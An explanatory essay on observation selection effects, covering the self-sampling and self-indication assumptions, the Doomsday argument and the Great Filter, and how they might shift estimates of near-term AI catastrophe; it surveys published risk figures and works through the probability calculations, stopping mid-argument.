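# How observation selection effects bear on estimates of near-term AI catastrophe

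## Selection effects and how they could change an AI forecast

A fishing net with six-inch holes catches no small fish. If someone uses it to pull a hundred fish out of a pond, and all of them are longer than six inches, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish, because any small fish would have slipped through. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* with this example, which comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Statisticians call this kind of distortion a selection effect, in which the way data are collected limits what the data can look like.

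An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because evidence can only come from places and histories in which an observer exists to gather it. In Bostrom's example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily on similar planets. Any species that asks how easily intelligent life evolves will find that its own planet produced it, whether one such planet in ten does so or one in a trillion. Our existence does count against theories on which intelligent life is so improbable that it should have arisen nowhere, because we would not exist if they were true.

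Some philosophers and forecasters think observation selection effects should change our estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Several arguments for a higher future risk start from the fact that we can only look back on a past that somebody survived. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and any errors in them occur at different steps, but they all use the same piece of probability theory.

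### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells you how far to change your mind when evidence comes in. For two rival hypotheses it is simplest to write it with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. If one of the two hypotheses must be right, odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the first mean it has a probability of 3/4.

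In the pond example, suppose that either all the fish are big or half of them are small, and that you find these equally likely, so your odds are 1 to 1. A net that catches fish at random brings up five, all big. This result was certain if every fish is big, but had a probability of (1/2)^5, or 1/32, if half are small. The likelihood ratio is therefore 32, your odds become 32 to 1, and you should be about 97% confident that the pond has no small fish.

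With the six-inch net, all five fish in the catch would be big under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your odds don't change. If you forget about the net, you mistakenly use a likelihood ratio of 32.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

It is unclear what probability to give the evidence "I exist, and this is where I find myself". Philosophers have two main rules for assigning one.

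Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class within the actual world. The reference class might be all humans, or all creatures able to think about the question. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by how many observers it contains who, for all you can tell, might be you. A world with a hundred times as many such observers as another gets a hundred times the weight.

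Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses a thought experiment called God's coin toss to show where the rules disagree. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

Before you look at your room number, the odds on heads under SSA are even, because the coin was fair and there would have been people in rooms either way. Under SIA, you also compare how many people would be in your situation, ten if heads and a thousand if tails, so the odds on heads are 1 to 100, or about 1%.

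Now you look and see that your room is among the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of 1/100 if it landed tails, since only ten people in a thousand would see it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100 in favour of heads, and under both rules you multiply your odds by 100. Even odds become 100 to 1 for heads, and odds of 1 to 100 become even.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads once you know you are in rooms 1 to 10 |
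|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

Each rule gives one answer that sounds sensible and one that sounds mad. Under SSA, you become almost sure how a fair coin fell once you learn that your room number is low, while under SIA you are almost sure from the start, just because you are alive.

To find the source of the disagreement, Olum replaces God with an experimenter with a large pool of volunteers. In one version, the experimenter flips the coin, then picks ten volunteers at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You are a hundred times more likely to be picked on tails, so everybody should agree that if you find yourself in a room, you should think tails 99% likely, and 50% likely once you see that your room number is ten or lower. In the other version, the experimenter has promised to include you however the coin lands, along with nine or 999 others.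 Being picked is then no evidence about the coin, and the SSA figures are clearly right.

The disagreement is about which version our existence resembles. Olum argues for the random one, because everybody in the rooms can reason in the same way there. The promise in the other version can cover at most ten people, and to apply it to yourself you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin fell. That seems a strong argument, but the random version oddly requires a pool of possible people waiting to be selected, and a defender of SSA can reply that no such pool exists.

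The choice of reference class is a further difficulty, but only for SSA. Suppose that on tails God makes ten humans and fills the other 990 rooms with chimpanzees, and you are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you should be 99% sure of heads, as before. If they do not, you were bound to be in a low-numbered room, and the probability of heads stays at 50%. Olum objects that your opinion about the coin then depends on how intelligent chimpanzees are, even though you already know you are not one. SIA counts only observers in your own situation, and there are ten of those whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability stays at 50%. The drawback of SIA is that it favours worlds with more observers before any other evidence has come in.

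Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that reasoning about observers needs no special rules. He holds that the same pattern of inference applies to any set of things under uncertain selection, and that framing it in terms of observers hides assumptions that ordinary probability theory would make explicit. A reader who agrees with him can still follow every calculation that uses SIA or SSA, but would then ask what selection process the calculation depends on.

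### The Great Filter

The Great Filter, a term the economist Robin Hanson introduced in the 1990s, is whatever makes it extremely rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Something must make this rare, since there are a great many planets and we see no such civilisation. The main obstacle may lie behind us, for instance if the first living cell was a freak accident. It may also lie ahead of us, which would make the filter a late one. In that case, almost every civilisation that gets as far as ours goes no further.

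### What the published estimates measure

Here, an AI catastrophe is an event driven by AI that kills most people or permanently takes control of the future from humanity. Other writers define it differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological extinction, permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment, counts any one of them as enough, and excludes disasters from which people could recover, however severe. The differences between these outcomes matter a good deal for selection effects, because extinction would leave nobody to observe that it had happened, while people who had lost control of the future could still keep records.

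"Near-term" means from a few years to a few decades, which is roughly when people expect AI to be able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2047.

Estimates of the risk come from several sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave in a large 2023 survey, and put the same question to 241 language models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers to questions about catastrophe that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters, gave in May and June 2026. The questions covered two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.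 Growiec and Prettner quote a March 2026 forecast from the platform Metaculus. In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly gave his own estimate.

| Who | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
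| Language models (Kauk) | The same | None given | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, slow progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) | The same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Metaculus (Growiec and Prettner) | Extinction or near-extinction, AI's share | 2100 | About 3% |
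| Evan Hubinger (Axios) | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

These figures measure different outcomes. The expert panel's threshold is lower than "most people", but it still means more than 800 million deaths, and a takeover that killed few people would not count. The threshold strongly affects the estimate. The same panel's median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks and found that they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That result is not comparable with the panel's 1% for 2030, because the paper counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

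Even one person's estimate can vary. Axios reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Growiec and Prettner list his "p(doom)" as about 50%. That term is looser and can include permanent disempowerment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguely defined outcome.

Some of the estimates also have ordinary selection problems, where the way a sample is collected skews the result. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question, the mean was 50.5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. Metaculus has a problem closer to observation selection. Growiec and Prettner relay the warning that its users can safely predict survival,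 because nobody would be left to collect points for predicting extinction. The language models' estimates add little independent evidence. Nearly a fifth of their explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks it likely that the models echo what people have already written.

The remaining differences reflect real disagreement. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that expects an uncontrollable agent. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) gives no probability but calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, because he doubts that AI systems can keep improving themselves without human help. These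 disagreements are unrelated to observation selection. People who expect different kinds of AI systems start from very different odds of catastrophe, and a selection argument, if it works, adjusts whatever odds they start with.

### Two routes from selection to a forecast

Selection effects could change a forecast through arguments from the fact that we exist now. The Doomsday argument treats a person's place in the order of births as evidence that the human future is short, and the SIA filter argument combines SIA with the absence of visible alien civilizations to conclude that a late filter is likely. Each argument gives a likelihood ratio by which a forecaster can multiply the prior odds. The researchers' median estimate is 5%, as is the expert panel's figure for 2050 under rapid progress, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. An argument that favoured AI catastrophe by a factor of ten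 would raise the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. A factor of a hundred would raise the probability to 84%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the factor is right and whether it applies to AI catastrophe in particular, as opposed to any early end or any failure to spread through space.

The other route is to correct for the fact that only survivors can read the historical record. Forecasters often take comfort from humanity's survival of earlier dangerous technologies, some of which came close to disaster. The claim that the past looks safer than it was, because nobody could have survived to observe an extinction, is called the anthropic shadow. Bostrom describes a similar problem for investors. Shares look like an excellent long-run investment partly because the best data come from the American and British stock exchanges, which have traded without a break for over a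 century. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out exchanges elsewhere, leaving only fragmentary records. Investors can at least look for those records, but nobody can do the same for a human extinction.

Unlike the first, this second route revises the weight of evidence that the forecaster has already used. Suppose she began at odds of 4 to 19, about 17%, and came down to 1 to 19, or 5%, because the historical record was free of catastrophe. If she then learned that she would have seen a clean record however dangerous the past had been, the likelihood ratio for that record would be 1, and she would have to go back to 17%. The correction would give her no reason to go higher, because it only removes the reassurance she took from the record.

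## The Doomsday argument: inferring the end from birth rank

The Doomsday argument applies SSA to the order in which people are born. It builds on an ordinary inference about numbered samples. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, imagines two identical-looking urns, one with ten balls numbered from 1 to 10 and the other with a million balls numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random, and find that it is number 7. The probability of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. The likelihood ratio is 100,000 in favor of the small urn, so you should be almost certain that you drew from it.

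The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to replace the balls with people, numbered by order of birth. He did not publish the idea, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. Leslie reasoned that if our descendants are going to fill the galaxy, anyone alive today is among the earliest humans, perhaps in the first 0.00001%. If humanity is about to die out, a person alive today is fairly typical, because the population has grown so fast that a large share of all humans ever born are alive now. Leslie held that we should treat our position as typical unless we have evidence to the contrary, and should therefore consider an early end likelier than we did before.

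One objection is that the people of the far future do not exist yet, so nobody alive today could have turned out to be one of them. Pereira (2017) quotes Leslie's reply in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose somebody plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, 5,000 people win and three lose, so you should bet on it too. The example shows that one reference class can include people from different times. But the plan fixes the number of later recipients in advance, and the number of future people may not be fixed in the same way.

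### The calculation, and how SIA undoes it

Let N be the total number of humans who will ever live and k your own birth rank, and let your reference class be all humans. Under SSA, you are equally likely to have any of the N ranks:

P(k | N) = 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

Suppose for simplicity that N, the total number of humans who will ever be born, is either 10^11 (a hundred billion) or 10^14 (a hundred trillion). After considering pandemics, nuclear weapons, AI and other risks, you give the smaller total a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Your birth rank is a thousand times more likely on the smaller total, so your odds become 1,000 to 9, or about 99%. Even if you had started at one in a thousand, you would end up at about 50%.

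Under SIA, you first weight each total in proportion to N, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 9,000. Your birth rank then multiplies them by a thousand, and they return to 1 to 9, or 10%. The same thing happens whatever totals you compare:

P(N | k) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N), for N of at least k

Bostrom accepts this arithmetic but rejects SIA. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of his book, he imagines physicists with two surviving theories of the universe. The first predicts a trillion trillion observers, and the second predicts a trillion times as many. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because SIA already makes the second a trillion times likelier. Olum is willing to side with the philosopher, though he allows that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion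 to the size of the universe it proposes, which would remove the larger universe's advantage.

He also thinks SSA has an oddity of its own. Suppose that in God's coin toss tails would produce ten billion people and heads some smaller number. Under SSA, your initial confidence in heads is 50% whether heads would produce a million people or only one, but it drops to zero if heads would produce nobody. Under SIA, your confidence falls smoothly to zero as that number shrinks.

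The dispute over SIA remains open. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* contends that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions, while *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive and recommends looking for another way to avoid the Doomsday argument. Other rules also disagree about the Doomsday argument. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal proposes updating on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, which leaves the prior unchanged. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a related method that keeps the 1/N factor.

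A correction like SIA's is uncontroversial in some ordinary cases. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version of the Doomsday argument in 1993, using a formula that he also applied to Stonehenge and the Berlin Wall. According to the formula, if you come across something at a random point in its life, there is a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. With 60 billion births so far, that range is between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births still to come. Gott left out prior probabilities, and Bostrom points out that a terrorist about to blow up Stonehenge should not use the formula to predict how long it will last.

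Gott's formula also ignores the fact that things that last longer are more likely to be around when you come across them. If you find a radioactive nucleus in a laboratory, to use Olum's example, you can't infer from its age how much longer it will last. You reach that correct conclusion only if you include the greater chance of finding a long-lived nucleus, which cancels Gott's factor just as SIA cancels the Doomsday factor. Olum also checked the formula against twenty years of Broadway shows. It gave a show in its first days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the actual figure was 78%. A defender of SSA can accept all this without applying the same correction to humanity, because short-lived and long-lived nuclei both exist, whereas only one of the possible human futures will.

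### From births to years

Someone who accepts SSA still has to convert births into dates. Brewer and colleagues put the birth rank of people alive today at about 5 × 10^10, so another 5 × 10^10 births would bring humanity to the smaller total in the example. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, kept up to date) gives 132 million births for 2025. At that rate, the remaining births would take about 380 years, or longer if the birth rate falls later this century, as the United Nations projects.

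The number of past births is uncertain. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives about 117 billion by 2022. If that is right, humanity has already passed 10^11, so the example needs a larger total. Bostrom uses 200 billion, which would leave more than 600 years at the current rate of births. A personal project, Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?*, estimates 55 to 82 billion, on the grounds that the Bureau assumes implausibly short lives before industrialisation.

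To apply the argument to a forecast for the next decade, we can keep k at 5 × 10^10 and split the 10% for the smaller total into, say, 1% for humanity ending in ten years, after another 1.3 billion births, and 9% for its ending in about 380 years.

| Future | Total births | Before you use your birth rank | Afterwards, under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends in ten years | 51.3 billion | 1% | 17.7% |
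| Humanity ends in about 380 years | 100 billion | 9% | 81.5% |
| Humanity continues to 10^14 births | 100 trillion | 90% | 0.8% |

The probability of an end within the decade rises nearly eighteenfold. Almost all of the increase comes from the third row. An end in ten years gains only a factor of about two over an end in 380 years, because the two totals differ by only that much. Nothing in the argument is specific to the decade in which powerful AI arrives, or to AI as the cause. Someone who attributed half of the risk in the first row to AI should still do so afterwards.

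Bostrom notes that a small N is compatible with millions of years of human life if the population shrinks drastically or people live much longer, so the Doomsday argument need not predict early extinction. An AI could also take control of the future but keep trillions of humans alive over the ages. That would be an AI catastrophe by the usual definition, but the Doomsday argument would make it less likely because N would be large.

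### Whether AI minds count

All of this assumes the reference class is humanity. Leslie thought that little depended on the choice of class, partly because he considered it unlikely that machines would take over human thought processes in the next few centuries. Bostrom replied that many people who had studied the matter expected this within decades. Leslie also thought you could define the class more or less as you liked, depending on whose future interested you.

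Bostrom shows that the freedom to choose a reference class leads to contradictions. One possible class is the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, assuming there will be such people for as long as there are humans. Someone who starts with a 25% chance that humanity will end before 2100 gets a different updated probability for that event from this class than from the class of all humans.

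With AI, the choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion. Suppose humanity dies out after 10^11 births and 10^14 conscious AI minds come after it. If those minds belong to your reference class, N is slightly more than 10^14, and your low birth rank lowers the odds of this future by a factor of a thousand relative to an extinction that leaves nobody behind. If they don't belong, N is 10^11, and your rank raises the odds of replacement by AI by a factor of a thousand relative to a human future with 10^14 births, just as it would for any other extinction at that point.

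Pereira develops the first option. He weights each moment of experience by how much consciousness it involves, since otherwise a typical observer on Earth would be some animal other than a human. A superintelligent AI would have a far larger mind than ours, and if anyone built one, there would probably be many. Such minds would make up most of the consciousness that ever exists, and we would be very atypical. He concludes that we probably won't create superintelligent AI.

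If Pereira is right, we have less reason to fear an expanding takeover, in which an AI seizes control and then spreads through space, at least if the AI is conscious. We would still not be safe because, as he says, we might destroy ourselves before we can build superintelligence. A LessWrong forum post, *The anthropic principle tells us that AGI will not be*, concludes instead that the AIs in a future they dominate would probably not be conscious, in which case the penalty would not apply to that future.

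A forecaster who avoids the question by assuming that machines cannot have experiences would disagree with most participants in the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), who thought conscious computer systems are possible in principle. Under SSA, then, the same takeover can become a thousand times more or less likely relative to other outcomes depending on whether the machines have experiences, which nobody can determine yet. Under SIA, the forecaster would keep their prior either way.

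### Importance instead of birth rank

In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen agrees that the argument from birth rank fails, but thinks that a similar one succeeds. He starts from the view, taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan and others, that we live in a "time of perils", in which humanity has become able to destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets, which would make it much safer. If this is so, people alive now are unusually important. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them could make to the total value of human history, whether or not they take it.

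He supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that only they are as important as we are. If humanity dies out in that period, after 100 billion people have lived, we are in the top 10% for importance. If it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, we are in the top 0.01%. Under SSA, being this important is a thousand times more likely if humanity dies out early. A reader who starts with a 5% probability of early extinction should therefore raise it to about 98%.

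Mogensen thinks SIA does not cancel these odds, although they are the same odds that birth rank gives and one would expect SIA to cancel both. The reason is that other evidence has already cancelled the SIA weight. Before you know your birth rank, you know the trivial fact "I am here now", and you know that exactly one person occupies this place and time whether or not humanity dies out early. Under SSA the chance of being that person is 1/N, which cancels the weight of N.

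Knowing "I am here now" implies that you were born before anyone who will exist only if humanity survives. Your birth rank therefore gives you no further evidence for early extinction, and the original Doomsday argument fails. But "I am here now" does not imply that you are important. Mogensen concludes that your importance is further evidence for early extinction, and that using the self-indication assumption (SIA) to cancel it would count SIA twice.

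His own numbers don't seem to support that last step. Once you know that you were born before anyone who exists only in the long future, you know you are one of the first 100 billion people. The same 10 billion of them are important whether humanity dies out early or survives, so your chance of being important is 10% in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1.

Once you know your place in time, your importance is no further evidence of early extinction, even though being here now does not imply being important. Together, the two facts favour early extinction by a factor of a thousand, the same as either one alone, and a single use of SIA brings you back to 5%. Mogensen's argument therefore has the same force as the original under both SSA and SIA.

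Mogensen tries to avoid the conclusion by questioning whether we are important. He considers the possibility that the danger never passes, which would make our situation ordinary, but a constant risk of 15% per century still gives a better than even chance of extinction within 450 years. He leans instead towards thinking that our efforts have almost no effect on the long-run future, in which case the argument does not apply. Someone who expects decisions about AI in this decade to settle humanity's fate cannot give this reply.

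### Known chances

Another reply to both arguments does not depend on whether SIA is correct. Olum imagines a gambler who is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies. If she reasons as the Doomsday argument requires, she should expect to lose, because a win would make her one of the earliest members of an enormous population. In another case, which Olum credits to Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and doing great damage to Earth without killing everyone. Humanity resolves to settle space on a huge scale if, and only if, the star explodes. By the same reasoning, this resolution makes an explosion unlikely, even if the star's fate was already settled and the light had not yet reached us.

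Teruji Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) appeals to the philosopher David Lewis's principle that, in ordinary situations, your confidence in an event should match its chance if you know the chance. The gambler knows the chances because the dice are fair, so her confidence should match them. If it should still match them after she learns her birth rank, then by Bayes' rule that rank must be equally likely whether she wins or loses, so the 1/N rule cannot be right here.

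Defenders of the argument can reply that the situation is not ordinary. When you drew ball number 7, you rightly stopped giving the small urn a 50% chance, because the ball was evidence of how the coin had landed. But you drew it after the toss, from the urn the toss had chosen. The gambler was born before she threw the dice, and her birth rank would have been the same however they fell. Leslie thought his argument much weaker if the future is undetermined, although Bostrom disagrees.

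Olum makes a related complaint that, under SSA, our prospects can depend on aliens too far away to affect us. Bostrom replies that SSA yields degrees of belief, not physical chances, so nobody is influencing anything at a distance. This answers the worry about distant influence but not Thomas's point, which is about what we should believe when we know the chances.

The reply works equally well against Mogensen's argument. The 10 billion people in his time of perils have the same power to affect the outcome whether or not humanity goes extinct, and they have it before the outcome occurs. If they knew that the chance of extinction was 5%, neither their importance nor their birth rank would give them a reason to believe anything else.

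But nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the outcome may not be random in the way a dice throw is. Suppose that either every method of controlling superhuman AI is bound to fail or a method that works is bound to be found in time, and that you give the first theory a 10% probability. The chance of catastrophe is then already 1 or 0, and you don't know which. Matching your beliefs to known chances tells you what to expect if each theory is true, but not whether your birth rank favours one theory over the other. Someone who uses SSA could still multiply the odds of the first theory by a thousand.

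To prevent this you need SIA, or a further rule that your birth rank is equally likely on any two theories that agree about the past. A good reason to want such a rule is that, without it, the probability of a disaster can depend on whether the uncertainty comes from real chance or from our ignorance, which Olum finds strange. A forecaster could give a 10% probability to a catastrophe that depends on a random event with a known 10% chance, but 99% to one that depends on an unknown fact about AI, even though she had initially given that 10% too.

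## Why the self-indication assumption puts the Great Filter ahead of us

SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, but it also implies that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. Katja Grace made this argument in a March 2010 blog post called *SIA doomsday*. Under SIA, you should expect many civilisations to have reached our stage. None of them has visibly spread through space, so something probably stops nearly all of them after that stage. Robin Hanson had rejected the Doomsday argument in 1998 because he preferred SIA. In *Very Bad News* (2010), he conceded that SIA implies a pessimistic conclusion after all, and said he would "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk.

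SIA cancels the Doomsday argument but makes a future filter more likely because, once you have used all your evidence, it weights each possible world by the number of people in your situation. In the Doomsday argument, exactly one person has your birth rank whether humanity dies out early or late, so the weights are equal. In Grace's argument, more civilisations reach our stage in worlds where the filter comes later, so SIA gives those worlds more weight.

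Her example has three planets and three stages of development: simple life, a technological civilisation confined to its planet, and a civilisation that spreads through space. In every possible world, one planet reaches the third stage, because we see no other civilisations in space but have no reason to think expansion is impossible. The worlds differ in where the other two planets fail, and she starts by treating these worlds as equally likely.

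| Where the other two planets fail | Planets with simple life | Planets reaching our stage | Planets that expand | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Before intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Before expansion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 60% |

Grace calculates the last column in two steps. The three worlds have three, five and seven inhabited stages, so SIA first changes equal odds to 3:5:7. Then you learn that you are at the middle stage, which accounts for one of the three places in the first world, one of the five in the second and three of the seven in the third, so the odds become 1:1:3. Grace points out that with a realistic number of planets, the final 3 would be enormous.

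### Two factors and an empty sky

Mark Xu gives a more general version of the argument in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which he based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Let p be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation later expands. The chance that a star produces an expanding civilisation is then p × q.

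We see no expanding civilisations, which implies that this product is tiny. If such a civilisation could have reached us from any of N stars, the probability of seeing none of these civilisations is roughly e^(−Npq), which is close to zero unless pq is about 1/N or less. N may be very large. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates that self-spreading machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would by now have filled over 99.9% of the universe if they had been launched from even one star in about 10^16.

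For illustration, Xu fixes the product at a milder 10^-10. He then assumes a log-uniform prior for p between 10^-10 and 1, so each of the ten orders of magnitude gets a probability of 10%. Its density is proportional to 1/p. Under SIA you multiply this density by p, because the number of civilisations like ours is proportional to p. The two factors cancel, leaving a flat density that puts 90% of the probability on values of p between 0.1 and 1.

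| Chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours (p) | Chance that such a civilisation expands (q) | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10^-10 to 10^-9 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10^-10 to 0.001 | 10^-7 to 1 | 70% | 0.1% |

Averaged over the whole range, our own chance of expanding falls from about 4% to about two in a billion. Finnveden (2019) explains why the two factors change so differently in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. The empty sky is evidence against high values of both p and q, but under SIA our existence is evidence for high values of p alone. Nothing we have observed so far offsets the evidence against high values of q.

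The model slightly overstates how strongly SIA favours the highest values of p. If p were close to 1, nearly every star would have had a civilisation, and we might expect to notice some of the nearby ones even if none had ever left its own star system. Xu therefore says that SIA raises p only to the point where an empty-looking galaxy would become very surprising.

### From a prior to a new estimate

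A forecaster will usually have some opinion about q already, from thinking about wars, pandemics and rockets, and will want to know how much to change it. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, derive a simple rule. They write γ for the rate at which civilisations like ours appear in a given volume of space, and give it a log-uniform prior because estimates of it differ by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Under SIA you multiply that prior by γ. You also multiply by the probability that nobody has yet overrun our part of the universe, which is e^(−cγq), where c depends on how fast civilisations spread and how long they have had. Adding up over all values of γ gives

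P(q | evidence) ∝ P(q) × ∫ (1/γ) × γ × e^(−cγq) dγ = P(q) × 1/(cq) ∝ P(q)/q

So you divide your prior for each value of q, the share of civilisations that expand, by q and rescale. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand or that one in 200 does. After the update, she favours the lower figure by 100 to 1, and her average estimate of humanity's chance of expanding falls from 25% to 1%.

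As with the Doomsday argument, the size of the change depends on whether the prior reflects a known chance or doubt about which theory is true, although here a known chance stays the same without any special rule. Consider two people who each give humanity a 5% chance of failing to expand. One is sure that 95% of civilisations at our stage expand and that we face the same odds as the rest. She has only one value of q, so dividing by it leaves her at 5%. The other is 95% confident that practically every civilisation expands, but gives a 5% probability to a theory on which only one in a thousand does. SIA multiplies the odds of that theory by a thousand, and he ends up about 98% confident that we will fail to expand.

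Olson and Ord add that the rule applies only to obstacles that every civilisation at our stage must face. A danger specific to Earth has no effect on how many other civilisations there are at our stage, so SIA gives no reason to revise our estimate of it.

They apply the same method to the speed of expansion, v, and the shift is much larger. They imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one arguing that no civilisation can spread faster than about a tenth of the speed of light and the other that nine-tenths is feasible. He splits his confidence evenly between them. The volume a civilisation can fill grows with the cube of its speed, so slow expansion leaves more empty space in which people like us can still appear. The method therefore divides his confidence in each speed by v³. The faster speed is nine times the slower one, and nine cubed is 729, so his confidence in the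 slow universe rises from 50% to 99.9%.

The 99.9% estimate doesn't take astronomical observations into account. If civilisations spread slowly, their light reaches us long before they do, so we should expect to see some. According to Olson and Ord's formula, his estimate would fall back to 50% after a fruitless search that would have detected every expanding civilisation within view, and to about 63% after one that would have detected half of them. Olson and Ord leave open how many the existing surveys would have detected. A fruitless search doesn't change the estimate of q, however, because it only limits how common expanding civilisations are, and they can be rare because civilisations like ours are rare.

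One test of this argument is whether very fast travel turns out to be practical. Olson and Ord predicted that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a probe at a fifth of the speed of light, would run into frustrating difficulties. If such travel proves practical, they say, that will discredit both their prediction about speed and the pessimism about survival. The original estimate of q would also be restored if humanity started expanding, but by then the forecast would no longer be needed.

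### Whether the other rules agree

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) argues that the main alternatives to SIA also raise the estimated risk of extinction. One is Neal's Full Non-indexical Conditioning, which updates on the existence of someone with exactly your memories. Such a person is more likely to exist if there are more people at our stage, so the method weights worlds in nearly the same way as SIA.

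SSA supports a late filter less reliably. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a blog post about the thesis, Grace explains that SSA favours worlds in which people at our stage make up a large share of the reference class, so the answer depends on who is in that class. In her three-planet example, the probability of a late filter rises from 33% to 45% if all life counts and each stage has the same population wherever it occurs. It rises to 43% if simple life is excluded and to 40% if expanding civilisations are excluded, but stays at 33% if only civilisations at our own stage count.

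Grace concluded that we should expect more danger as long as we think one of the three rules is right. This holds for SIA and Neal's method, but for SSA only if the reference class extends beyond our own stage. If the class includes people at later stages, the effect is basically the Doomsday argument. If it includes earlier creatures, SSA makes smaller past filters more likely, which leaves more of the filter ahead.

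Brewer and colleagues propose a fourth rule, which is meant to stop the inference from our existence to a crowded universe. They call it Full Indexical Conditioning. They imagine a woman called Alice who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. Under Neal's rule, starting from log-uniform priors, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, merely because she exists. Brewer and colleagues find that absurd. Their remedy is to ask for the probability that Alice exists and that she is the one selected from all the observers there are. If there are M observers, and each has a minute chance ε of being exactly like her, then

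P(Alice exists and is selected | M) = εM × 1/M = ε, for M of at least 1

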